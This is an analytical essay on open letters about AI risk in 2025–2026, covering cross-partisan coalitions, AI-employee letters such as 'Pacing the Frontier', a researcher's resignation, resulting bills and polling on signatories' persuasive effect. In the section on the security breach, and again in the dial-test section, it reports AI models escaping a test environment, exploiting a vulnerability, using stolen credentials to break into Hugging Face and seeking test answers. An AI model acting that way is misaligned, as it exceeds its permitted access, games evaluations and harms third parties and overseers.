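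Suleyman's signature is stronger evidence than a campaigner's, because a prohibition could stop his own project. It is weaker if he thinks his version of superintelligence would qualify as safe, or if he agrees only with the spirit of the text. Readers who signed up to resist Silicon Valley may find him harder to accept as an ally than Bannon.

### The same demand for different reasons

Bannon's own case against AI is largely about work and power. AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap*, relaying an Axios report, describes fears among Trump's supporters that AI will destroy working-class jobs. It says Bannon attacked the administration's alliance with technology companies as "crony capitalism". He also worries about the unknown. According to *Excerpts on AI*, he compared AI to "a bottomless pit" at the National Conservatism Conference.

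At the same conference, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies urged conservatives to work with labour unions, which he said had long experience of confronting new technology. The Future of Life Institute therefore didn't create the alliance from nothing, which makes the signatures somewhat more informative. In Hardin's release, Toscano attributes his support for the declaration to concern for the family, which he accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of trying to replace.

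Weingarten came to the declaration through her union's rules for AI in schools. She told Nguyen that lawmakers could resist a teachers' union acting alone, but would be more nervous if it joined other unions, religious groups and some political opponents. In Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026), she asked Congress and the administration to make sure a human was in charge, "not a robot and not a chatbot". That demand is close to the declaration's first heading, but she could make it without believing that AI might cause extinction.

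Ben Cumming, the Future of Life Institute's head of communications, presents this range as a strength. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, he calls AI the only issue on which Bannon, Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders are "fighting for the same thing". The article adds that the new allies don't necessarily share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears. In Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Peyton Hornberger of the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI distinguishes people worried about immediate harms from people worried about existential threats.

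People can support the same law for different reasons. A prohibition on superintelligence satisfies both someone who wants to save jobs and someone who wants to prevent extinction. Their different reasons become a problem when a government or company offers less than a prohibition. It would be hard to grant only half of the superintelligence statement, but a legislature could pass the declaration's rules on chatbots and children and ignore its other principles. Some family groups might then consider the job largely done, while people who joined because of superintelligence would have gained almost nothing.

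Officials can find parts of the programme they like. Five days after publishing the declaration, the institute announced that Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida had directed state agencies to work with it on a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. The announcement is evidence that the institute had access to a prominent Republican, but not that the declaration produced that access. Neither project concerns superintelligence.

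Press coverage focused mainly on the breadth of the declaration's support. Nguyen called the range of signatories the broadest she had seen on a political document, and Dawn ran an AFP report under the headline *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*. Neither article's headline focused on an individual.

Supporters could choose how much of this breadth to show their own audiences. Ekō, a campaigning group that gathers mass signatures for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, attacks billionaires such as Musk and Altman and credits the text to experts, workers, parents and faith leaders. Its appeal doesn't name Bannon, Beck or any other conservative. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), by contrast, reposted the opening of Nguyen's article, in which church leaders and conservative academics sit next to union representatives.

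Ekō's approach probably works with left-wing readers, who can support the text without thinking about Bannon. But they may feel deceived when they find out who else signed, and they don't get the evidence that an unlikely alliance was supposed to provide.

### Humans First and the limits of working together

It is hard to find anyone who publicly refused to sign either text because of who else had signed. The best evidence of what such objections look like comes from Humans First, an advocacy group that recruited on both the left and the right. It held a town hall in a New York church in March 2026. Its organisers included Allen, several people from left-wing campaigns, and Amy Kremer, a Trump ally who had helped to organise the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

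Spitfire News, whose reporter attended, objected that left-wing campaigners might help to pass AI laws that Trump's administration or governors such as DeSantis would then enforce. This objection had little to do with reputation. Nearly everyone in the audience said they worried about mass surveillance, yet Humans First supported a Florida bill that could require people to prove their age to use chatbots. Alexander McCoy, the group's Left Coalition Director, said that the fight against big AI companies had given him "weird bedfellows", including people he agreed with on almost nothing else.

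McCoy's answer works better for an open letter than for a law. A progressive gives Bannon no new power by signing a statement beside him, but may do so by helping his allies pass a bill. The objection becomes more serious as a coalition gets closer to success and its members have to agree on who will carry out their demands.

The left-right version of Humans First lasted only a month after the town hall, then relaunched as a conservative organisation led by Kremer. In Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), she says the original plan was "a great idea" in theory, but that left and right use different language and work in completely different ways. Letters may be less prone to this problem because signatories, unlike people running an organisation, don't have to agree on a message every week.

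On 18 May 2026, the new group Humans First published a letter from more than 60 people loyal to Trump, including Bannon. They asked him to have the most powerful AI models examined and approved before release. The signatories were chosen for one reader who already trusts many of them, rather than drawn from both left and right.

Critics on the right still objected. Humans First grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety, which received early funding from Open Philanthropy, an organisation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The writer Jordan Schachtel said somebody had packaged the group to sell regulation to conservatives. Kremer replied that the group had taken no money from Moskovitz and had separated from the center before she joined. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that Sacks had already called the earlier, bipartisan version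 "a censorship power play" during its New York meeting.

Many progressives consider Bannon the discredited ally in these coalitions, while critics such as Schachtel see the AI safety movement and its donors that way. Humans First could remove its left-wing organisers, but it couldn't change its origins.

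## Letters signed only by AI company employees: 2026

In 2026, employees of AI companies produced two letters that only people in their industry could sign. This rule kept out Bannon, Prince Harry and the protest groups without anyone having to turn them away, but it also meant that every signatory worked for a company that many readers distrust.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The first letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", came out in February and was about military uses of AI. The Pentagon wanted permission to use commercial AI models in two ways that Anthropic had ruled out. These were domestic mass surveillance and killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. In the letter, staff at Google and OpenAI urged their own companies to refuse as well.

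The signatories accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. They wrote, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The letter was meant to create what the Center for AI Safety had called common knowledge, but mostly among the signatories themselves.

Employees could sign anonymously, but the organisers verified where they worked. Anonymous signatories can't discredit a letter or lend it prestige, because nobody knows who they are. Readers learn only how many of them signed. That may be enough for a Google engineer who wonders whether her colleagues agree with her, but a senator would probably rather see names.

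The Decoder reported nearly 50 signatures from OpenAI employees and 175 from Google employees early on. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later reported a total close to 1,000. Early signatures may have encouraged later ones, but the Pentagon had also taken action against Anthropic in the meantime, and that alone could have prompted people to sign.

The dispute at Google continued after the letter. ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reports that in April more than 560 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. By then, Google was reportedly close to a deal with the Pentagon.

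### "Pacing the Frontier"

The second letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July. It asks the US government, in a single sentence, to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. The signatories feared that it could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition would prevent any company or country from slowing down alone.

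The signatories ask for the means to slow down later, not for anyone to slow down now. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* made this clear, but Hadas Gold reported for CNN that they had urged the government "to slow the pace" of AI development.

The list had 1,134 names on the first day, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports 1,324 by 2 August. About 86% of these people had therefore signed by the end of launch day, before most of the press coverage. If early signatures led other people to sign, this must have happened mainly in private.

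The signatories included Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to start his own company. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi wrote that SpaceX, which now owns Musk's xAI, was the only company conspicuously missing. Thezvi does not name Altman among the prominent signatories, although Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

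Readers can confirm many of the senior names. Anthropic announced that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed, and other signatories posted their reasons. For most of the junior names, readers have to trust the organisers, though they handled at least one entry individually. An OpenAI employee known online as roon signed with a real name, but the organisers listed the pseudonym because they thought it was "cooler".

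On launch day, the computer scientist Andrew Trask compared the number of signatories with the number of staff at three companies.

| Company | Signatories | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough, because Trask counted signatories by searching the letter's web page for each company's name and took the staff numbers from LinkedIn, where people don't always update their profiles. The Google figure is the least reliable. Its staff number, 10,219, is far below Google's total and presumably covers only DeepMind, while some of the 199 signatories may work elsewhere in Google. But Anthropic's share is about three times OpenAI's, so the errors would have to be very large to change the order.

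The low shares don't show that everyone else disagreed, because many employees may never have been invited. Thezvi thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people. But the list is lopsided, with Anthropic supplying almost half of the first-day names and only about 40 coming from outside the three companies in the table.

### The security breach a week earlier

OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that two of its models, the just-released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system, had escaped from an internal test environment. As Nolan describes it, the models found a previously unknown vulnerability and used it to reach the open internet. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected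 the intrusion to its own testing.

Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. The breach very likely also persuaded some people to sign a letter the following week.

OpenAI's disclosure can't explain the whole letter, however. Axios reports that Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, almost seven weeks earlier. Both companies also endorsed the letter within about a day. Employees had been trying to influence their managers in February, but in July their managers agreed with them, and one company had helped draft the letter.

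A reader commenting on thezvi's post thought this was a weakness. He argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in 2023, and that AI workers would have no more influence on national policy than the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons. Another commenter, who sometimes talks to policymakers, disagreed, writing that policymakers know they don't know what matters, so a credible public signal gives them cover to act. Both could be right if the letter helps only officials who already want to act.

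### The charge of self-interest

Some opponents dismissed the letter as a product of greed or delusion. The suspicion of greed is reasonable, because slowing all AI companies at once could preserve the lead of those already in front, and many signatories presumably own shares in them. OpenAI also had an obvious reason to want to look responsible that week.

OpenAI's other commitments made its position harder to interpret. Four days before "Pacing the Frontier", Microsoft had organised a letter against restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI later joined the 235 companies that had signed it, but Anthropic did not. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* noted how quickly the labs had moved from championing openness to asking for a way to slow down. A company can support both letters without contradicting itself, but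 widely available models would make it harder to control the pace of development.

The leading AI companies also have a financial reason to oppose a slowdown. They have raised enormous sums on the promise of rapid progress, and a slowdown would delay the returns. The letter created little risk of such a delay because it asked only for tools. It is therefore better evidence that the signatories are worried than that they would accept a slowdown.

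This evidence is weaker than the number of signatures suggests. An Anthropic employee who signed was publicly agreeing with her chief executive, which takes little courage. If she would have signed anything he signed, her signature adds no evidence beyond his, like the scientist in the earlier example who copies the first. Agreement between companies is harder to explain this way. An OpenAI researcher has no reason to please Amodei, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the consensus was striking because of the industry's "bitter rivalries".

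### What a stronger demand would have cost

The blogger Thezvi considered the letter about as strong as it could be without losing signatories. Thezvi thought it was important that the organisers separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one, wrote "pace" instead of "pause", and avoided spelling out the threat to human survival.

Several signatories wanted no more than this. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy called the letter the first of its kind to seem "meaningfully reasonable", and promised to fight a permanent pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause. But Leo Gao and Micah Carroll, both of OpenAI, also signed. Gao thinks people must coordinate a slowdown to survive, and Carroll wrote that the world may soon urgently want an indefinite ban.

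The most useful comparison is Dean Ball, who in 2025 called the superintelligence statement counterproductive and silly. By July 2026, he was working at OpenAI, and he signed "Pacing the Frontier". He said he did not know whether a slowdown would be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. His earlier objections had been to the demand rather than to Bannon, and the new demand met at least some of them. But Ball had also changed jobs and seen the Hugging Face breach, so the new wording may not be why he signed.

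Nate Soares, who had signed both the pause letter and the superintelligence statement, could not sign this one because he didn't work for an AI company, but he commented on it clause by clause. He praised the warning about automated research but said the letter was "softpedaling". He suspected that "emerging risks" would make readers think of models that break into other companies, while many signatories meant machines that could replace humanity. He would have written that society may need "the option to stop" before automated research accelerates out of control.

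Thezvi preferred Soares's version but thought the word "stop" would have lost the letter many signatories. That is probably right, given what viemccoy and Wildeford said. The organisers may still have chosen badly, because they wanted a policy rather than a long list of names.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the mild letter had a 20% chance of producing a policy worth 10 points, an expected value of 2. If a stronger letter with half the names had a 5% chance of producing a policy worth 60 points, its expected value would be 3, and the organisers should have accepted the shorter list. But if losing those names reduced the chance to 3%, the stronger letter's expected value would be only 1.8. The choice depends on how much officials care about the missing names, which nobody has measured.

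The organisers seem to have had particular officials in mind. The request begins with "building on work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". Soares read this as the companies trying to look as if they had things under control. Thezvi read it as a pitch to the White House, which had spent the previous two months restricting the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials have less to explain when they continue an existing policy than when they adopt a new one.

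This vagueness also has a drawback. Tim Fist, a policy researcher, pointed out that the letter neither describes the intended interventions nor gives evidence that would convince lawmakers. In 2023, the heads of AI companies signed the extinction statement, which included no policy request. Three years later, Amodei signed a request for tools, which is a stronger commitment but still leaves him free to oppose almost any particular use of them.

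### One resignation

On 8 September, six weeks after the letter, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives", and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) described him as a low-level employee who had been at Anthropic for four months. His post had 142 million views within two days.

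Better-known people had attracted far less attention. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a similar post by Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI, drew 6.1 million views when he left in 2024. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in 48 hours. X may count several views from one person, but that would not explain such large differences.

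Politicians of both parties responded within days. Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses the need to beat China, called the risk "scary as hell". Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of racing to build "a death machine". Coxon was unknown to the public and so had no party for voters to dislike, unlike the famous politicians who put people off in Nicholson's experiments.

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had turned against data centres. Three polling and research groups found that opposition first reached a majority in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. People who already resent an industry may be quicker to believe the worst about it.

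This could explain why Coxon reached more people than Leike, but it can't explain why he had a greater effect than the July letter, which came out months after opinion had turned. Events may explain some of the later change. PBS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced over the summer, about a week apart, that their models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Then, two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The July letter may also have prepared people to take him seriously.

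Coxon's message also differed from that of the letter, which says that a good future "is not guaranteed". He said that the technology could kill us all, and complained that executives choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press while expressing fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at over 10%. The organisers could hardly have kept all 1,134 signatories if the letter had included that estimate.

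Coxon had also given up equity. He told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would vest, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still held shares in OpenAI. Accusing a company of recklessness is a strange way to promote it, though a cynic could say that frightening claims about AI raise the value of those shares too.

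Luck may account for much of the rest. Lichtenberg describes "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A post that happens to spread early can reach a huge audience while an equally good one goes mostly unnoticed. One resignation doesn't show that a blunt insider will usually outperform a careful letter, especially since Leike and Sharma were insiders too.

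The attention also had drawbacks. Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon's warning left the public anxious and unsure what to do next. A letter with a specific request is less likely to do that. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, treated the insiders' statements as a threat. David Sacks, now chair of the president's council of science advisers, said Anthropic must delay its planned sale of shares to the public until someone had investigated Coxon's claims, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Even if talk of extinction is a marketing strategy, it also gives opponents an argument against the share sale.

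### What companies and lawmakers did next

The order of events limits how much credit the letter can take.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a coordinated pause mechanism |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach |
| 23 July | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 28 July | "Pacing the Frontier" appears |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
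| 29 September | Senate talks on a bipartisan safety bill are at a standstill |
| Early December | Lawmakers present the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act |

The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits of large AI developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Its sponsors, a Republican and a Democrat, took it from a longer draft they had already released. The text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026) lists loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident and is dated the day after OpenAI's disclosure, so even the breach probably had little influence on it. The AI Kill Switch Act, also bipartisan, came days after the breach, according to Settra's *The Framework Podcast 07.28.2026* (2026), and the breach may have influenced it more. Both bills came before the letter was published, so it cannot have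 influenced them.

Lawmakers were still reacting to the breach in September. The day after Coxon resigned, Republican senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI to ask about Hugging Face, and Rozen notes that several others had sent similar requests in the preceding weeks.

Accounts differ on what prompted the main Senate bill, which Cruz was negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune. LaCasse (2026) reports that Coxon's resignation largely prompted it. But Ashley Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that two days after he resigned, companies and campaigners were already commenting on a draft. His resignation may have made the bill more urgent, but it can hardly have prompted it. Cruz said the bill would address catastrophic biological and nuclear threats, a different subject from the pace of AI research.

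The urgency did not last. In mid-September, the negotiators were considering a duty of care that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that companies were taking reasonable precautions, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Two weeks later, Cruz admitted that the parties still had no agreement, Everett and Gold report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

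The administration had already rejected a pause. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said on the day Coxon resigned that the US couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The letter's signatories had tried to answer this objection by asking for an international effort.

Companies publicly went further than the letter had. Less than a week after Coxon's post, the leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development, and AI stocks fell around the world. OpenAI also asked Congress to pass safety legislation before it adjourned. The companies had signed or endorsed the July letter, so they may already have been moving toward these positions rather than responding to the letter.

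By 4 December, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The SAFE AI Act most closely matches the letter and is the first to address pacing directly. It would let a government testing body limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow, and could in effect ban fully automated AI research. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

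The letter and the bill both deal with pacing, which is the best sign that the letter influenced anyone in Congress. But one of the bill's sponsors, Don Beyer, was already warning about superintelligence when the 2025 statement came out. The bill would also go well beyond the employees' request by giving a regulator the power to slow companies down, not just helping to develop the tools to do so.

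## Polls and message tests on who speaks about AI risk

On 28 July 2026, the day AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier", an American messaging firm began playing warnings about AI to groups of conservatives and liberals. One script asked people to worry about AI because three AI executives were worried. This was unusual, since most polls on AI ask only what people think of a policy. Such polls can show that a letter's demand is popular, but not whether its signatories raised or lowered support for it. Researchers can measure that effect only by giving different people the same message from different speakers.

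### Three executives and one hacking incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of dial tests, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a message as they hear it. The participants were conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The report doesn't disclose who paid for the tests, how many people took part or how the firm recruited them. Engagious also runs monthly focus groups of swing voters in partnership with NPR, according to NPR's *5 takeaways from a year of listening to swing voters* (2026).

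The first script argued that people should take catastrophic risks from AI seriously because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run companies building it, had warned about them. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

Republicans like Musk far more than Democrats do, so his popularity alone should have produced the opposite result. Conservatives may have been reacting to Altman and Amodei, or they may have doubted talk of catastrophe whoever it came from. Liberals may have been ready to believe the warning without any names. Nobody heard the first script without the names, so the test can't distinguish these explanations.

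For the second round, the firm replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people stopped seeing the future dangers as implausible scaremongering.

We can't tell whether the names were the problem, because when the firm took them out, it also put in the incident, replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and admitted that the risks sound like science fiction.

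As with the two letters of 2023, the total difference doesn't show how much each change contributed. The names might even have helped a little, while the incident helped much more. To find out, the firm would have needed to test two more scripts, one with both the names and the incident and one with neither.

The tests suggest that a true story about what AI has done can persuade people who are not moved by executives' warnings. This fits with ten experiments on COVID-19 by Baxter-King et al. (2025), in which factual information worked with supporters of both parties, while endorsements from politicians and celebrities often backfired.

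In the first round, participants also supported all six policies that the firm proposed, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So the executives may have failed to convince conservatives of the danger without reducing support for the policies. An unpersuasive signatory may matter less to organisers who want a law than to those who want people to believe in the risk.

### A bill with Musk on one side and Pelosi on the other

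In September 2024, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, polled 1,018 likely voters in California about SB 1047, a state bill that would have made developers of large AI models adopt safety protocols and undergo audits. According to *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, the institute wrote the questions with Dean Ball, an opponent of the bill, because critics had objected to earlier polls on it. Ball later attacked the superintelligence statement and signed "Pacing the Frontier".

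The pollsters asked about the bill in three ways. In one question, they described it, gave a few arguments from each side and asked whether people supported it. In another, they gave different arguments and asked which side people agreed with more. In the third, they listed prominent supporters and opponents along with their reasons.

| What people read | All voters in favour | Democrats | Republicans |
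|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the bill, with arguments | 62% | 68% | 53% |
| More arguments from both sides | 54% | 61% | 46% |
| Named supporters and opponents, with arguments | 48% | 50% | 47% |

On the last question, 33% sided with the opponents and 19% were unsure. The listed supporters were Musk, Hinton, Bengio, the *Los Angeles Times*, a large trade union and most of the state legislature. The opponents included Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the US House, and London Breed, the Democratic mayor of San Francisco, as well as academics, civil society groups, AI startups and investors.

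Between the second question and the third, support for the bill fell by 11 points among Democrats but rose by one point among Republicans. The fall among Democrats is probably too large to be chance, even in a subsample of a few hundred people, and is what we would expect if Musk's name put them off the bill.

Pelosi's name could also explain this result. A Democrat with no opinion of Musk could have moved to the other side because she trusts Pelosi. Musk also appeared beside two eminent scientists and a union, who may have offset some of the harm he did. The poll measures only the combined effect of everyone on both lists.

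The third question also added new arguments along with the names. The second question's objections were that the bill might concentrate power in the AI industry and that national government should deal with long-term risks. In the third, the critics complained of vague language and burdens on small companies. Some Democrats may have found these complaints more persuasive. Siding with a list of people is also different from supporting a bill, since a voter can want the bill and dislike everyone who backs it.

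Still, Democrats preferred the supporters, who included Musk, to the opponents, who included Pelosi, by 50% to 32%. If Musk's name hurt the supporters, the effect was too small to erase their lead among Democrats.

The poll also suggests that readers weigh a letter's signatories against its critics. An open letter lists only its supporters, but a reporter will usually find someone to criticise it, and readers may care more about the critic. Experiments that compare a letter signed by Bannon with an unsigned one would miss the critic's effect.

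### Tests that change the speaker

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied the speaker in a controlled experiment, although their subject was AI's effect on the environment rather than its dangers to humanity. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Four groups each read a message from either a scientist or a journalist, saying either that AI can save energy or that it consumes a great deal. The fifth group read no message.

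Everyone then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The table shows how much each message changed these ratings compared with reading nothing.

| Message | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The message had a large effect on people's responses, but who delivered it made almost no difference. The only statistically significant difference between the two speakers was that people preferred an AI-enabled refrigerator somewhat more when the person praising AI's environmental benefits was a scientist. Brodeur and colleagues measured more than a dozen outcomes for each message, so chance alone would produce about one such result.

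There are good reasons not to apply this finding to Musk or Bannon. The journalist was reporting what scientists had found, so both versions relied on scientists. Neither speaker had a party affiliation, a fortune or a record of offending people. If the five groups were equal, each had about 430 people. That is enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.19 standard deviations between speakers, but not one as small as the radical flank effect Simpson and colleagues found. The result is better evidence that a letter with a good reporter doesn't need a professor than that names don't matter.

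Mitts and Raviv (2024) came closer to the subject of AI letters in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*. In a preregistered survey experiment, they randomly varied both what a message said about AI and who delivered it, then measured support for regulation. Their abstract describes this design but gives no results. The messages covered racial bias, job automation and the social effects of language models, not extinction or superintelligence.

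A smaller test used real people's warnings. *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* surveyed 300 Americans in April 2023, in groups of 50, before and after showing each group a different news item. One was a CNN interview in which Stuart Russell argued for a pause, and another was a CNBC piece with Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic at New York University. Russell and Marcus made their own arguments, so if one persuaded more people, the reason could be what he said rather than who he was. With 50 people in each group, a comparison of their final answers could reliably detect only differences of about 0.56 standard deviations or more. Adjusting for their earlier answers would make somewhat smaller differences detectable.

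In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about different dangers of AI, rather than different speakers, on 1,063 people. They found that threats to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. These results can help organisers choose what a letter should warn about, but not whom to ask to sign it.

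### Surveys on the letters of 2023

Five days after the pause letter came out, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69% supported it. YouGov began the question by telling them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, and did not mention any opponents.

That could easily have inflated the figure, so the pollster ran a second survey with three versions of the question. Support was 58% when the question only described a pause, 61% when it mentioned the technology leaders, and 60% when it also mentioned the other side (results cited in Elsey and Moss, 2023, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*).

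This is the closest thing to an experiment on an AI letter's signatories, and the version that mentioned them scored about three points higher. Their effect may be smaller than that, because the same version also gave the leaders' reason, "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have persuaded people on its own. The gap could also be due to chance unless the groups were very large, since detecting a three-point difference reliably would take about 4,200 people per version.

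The leaders were also anonymous. A thousand unnamed experts are probably the most respectable signatories a letter could have, since a reader can't dislike any of them. If they add so little, one more respected name probably wouldn't add much to public support either. The survey never mentioned Musk, so it doesn't show whether his name would reduce support.

Comparing separate surveys would have been misleading here. The version with the technology leaders got 61% in the second survey, but much the same wording got 69% in the first. That 8-point difference was more than twice the apparent effect of the signatories.

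The same problem affects Elsey and Moss's own survey for Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that funded it. On 14 April 2023, they told 2,444 Americans that "some" technology leaders wanted a pause and others opposed it. They estimated that 51% of adults supported a pause and 25% opposed it. They suggest their more neutral wording might explain the lower support, but in the other pollster's experiment, mentioning opponents reduced support by only one point. Elsey and Moss also let people choose a neutral answer, which 20% did, and recruited from a different online panel.

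A poll found no clear difference between the parties in support for a pause, two weeks after headlines had tied the idea to Musk, who was already unpopular with Democrats. The poll question didn't mention Musk's involvement, so either his involvement had not turned Democrats against a pause or few of them knew about it.

Rethink Priorities (2023) ran a similar survey that June, a few days after the extinction statement came out. It showed people the statement and asked whether they agreed. From 2,407 responses, it estimated that 59% of American adults agreed and 26% disagreed.

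Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a follow-up survey that asked a new sample to explain their answers. Two researchers sorted the comments of the 342 people who disagreed into categories, and a comment could fit more than one.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
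| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fears come from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

None of the categories concerns the signatories. The last category contains only two comments, so Rethink Priorities would probably have reported even a handful of complaints about Altman or the other company heads. The closest to such a complaint among the published examples was "I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies."

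This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people were responding to a sentence and may not have known or remembered who had signed it. People are also often wrong about why they hold an opinion. Someone whose real reason is distrust of technology companies may sincerely say that climate change is more urgent.

The comments do show that a few words can put people off, even in a statement that Hendrycks had kept to 22 words so that nobody could object to small details. Many people objected specifically to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and some of them thought AI should be monitored anyway.

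### How much support exists without any names

Letters that ask for limits on superintelligence start from a strong position with the American public. The Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults that ended in early October 2025, a few weeks before it published its superintelligence statement. Respondents could not have been reacting to Bannon's or Prince Harry's signature, because neither had been announced yet.

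In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 64% said that developers should never build "superhuman AI" (30%) or should build it only after confirming that it can be made safe and controlled. Only 16% wanted development to continue as normal or as fast as possible. Just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. The survey presented both sides, describing the enormous benefits that supporters expected and the extreme risks that critics feared, but a sponsor that campaigns on the subject chose the questions.

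The figures were higher still in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. In that poll, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, including 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans. People tend to agree with statements in polls, so the true level of support may be lower, but that tendency would not explain why the parties are so close.

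When four in five people in both parties already agree with a demand, a signatory can't win over many more but could still drive some away. If public support is the only consideration, adding a divisive name isn't worth the risk.

How pollsters pose a choice can matter much more than any effect of names in these surveys. The June poll asked about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, but only 21% did when the alternative was mandatory safety standards.

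These numbers fit Lermen's argument that a moderate proposal can make a stricter one look extreme, but they could also arise without any voter changing her mind. A voter who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least will choose the ban over no regulation but reject it when the alternative is standards. Organisers of a ban letter would then lose her support when someone offers standards, even if she thinks no worse of the ban than before.

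High support also doesn't mean people care very much. In April 2023, when half the public supported a pause, Elsey and Moss estimated that 72% worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. A famous signatory might help by getting people who already agree to pay attention, an effect that questions about support would miss.

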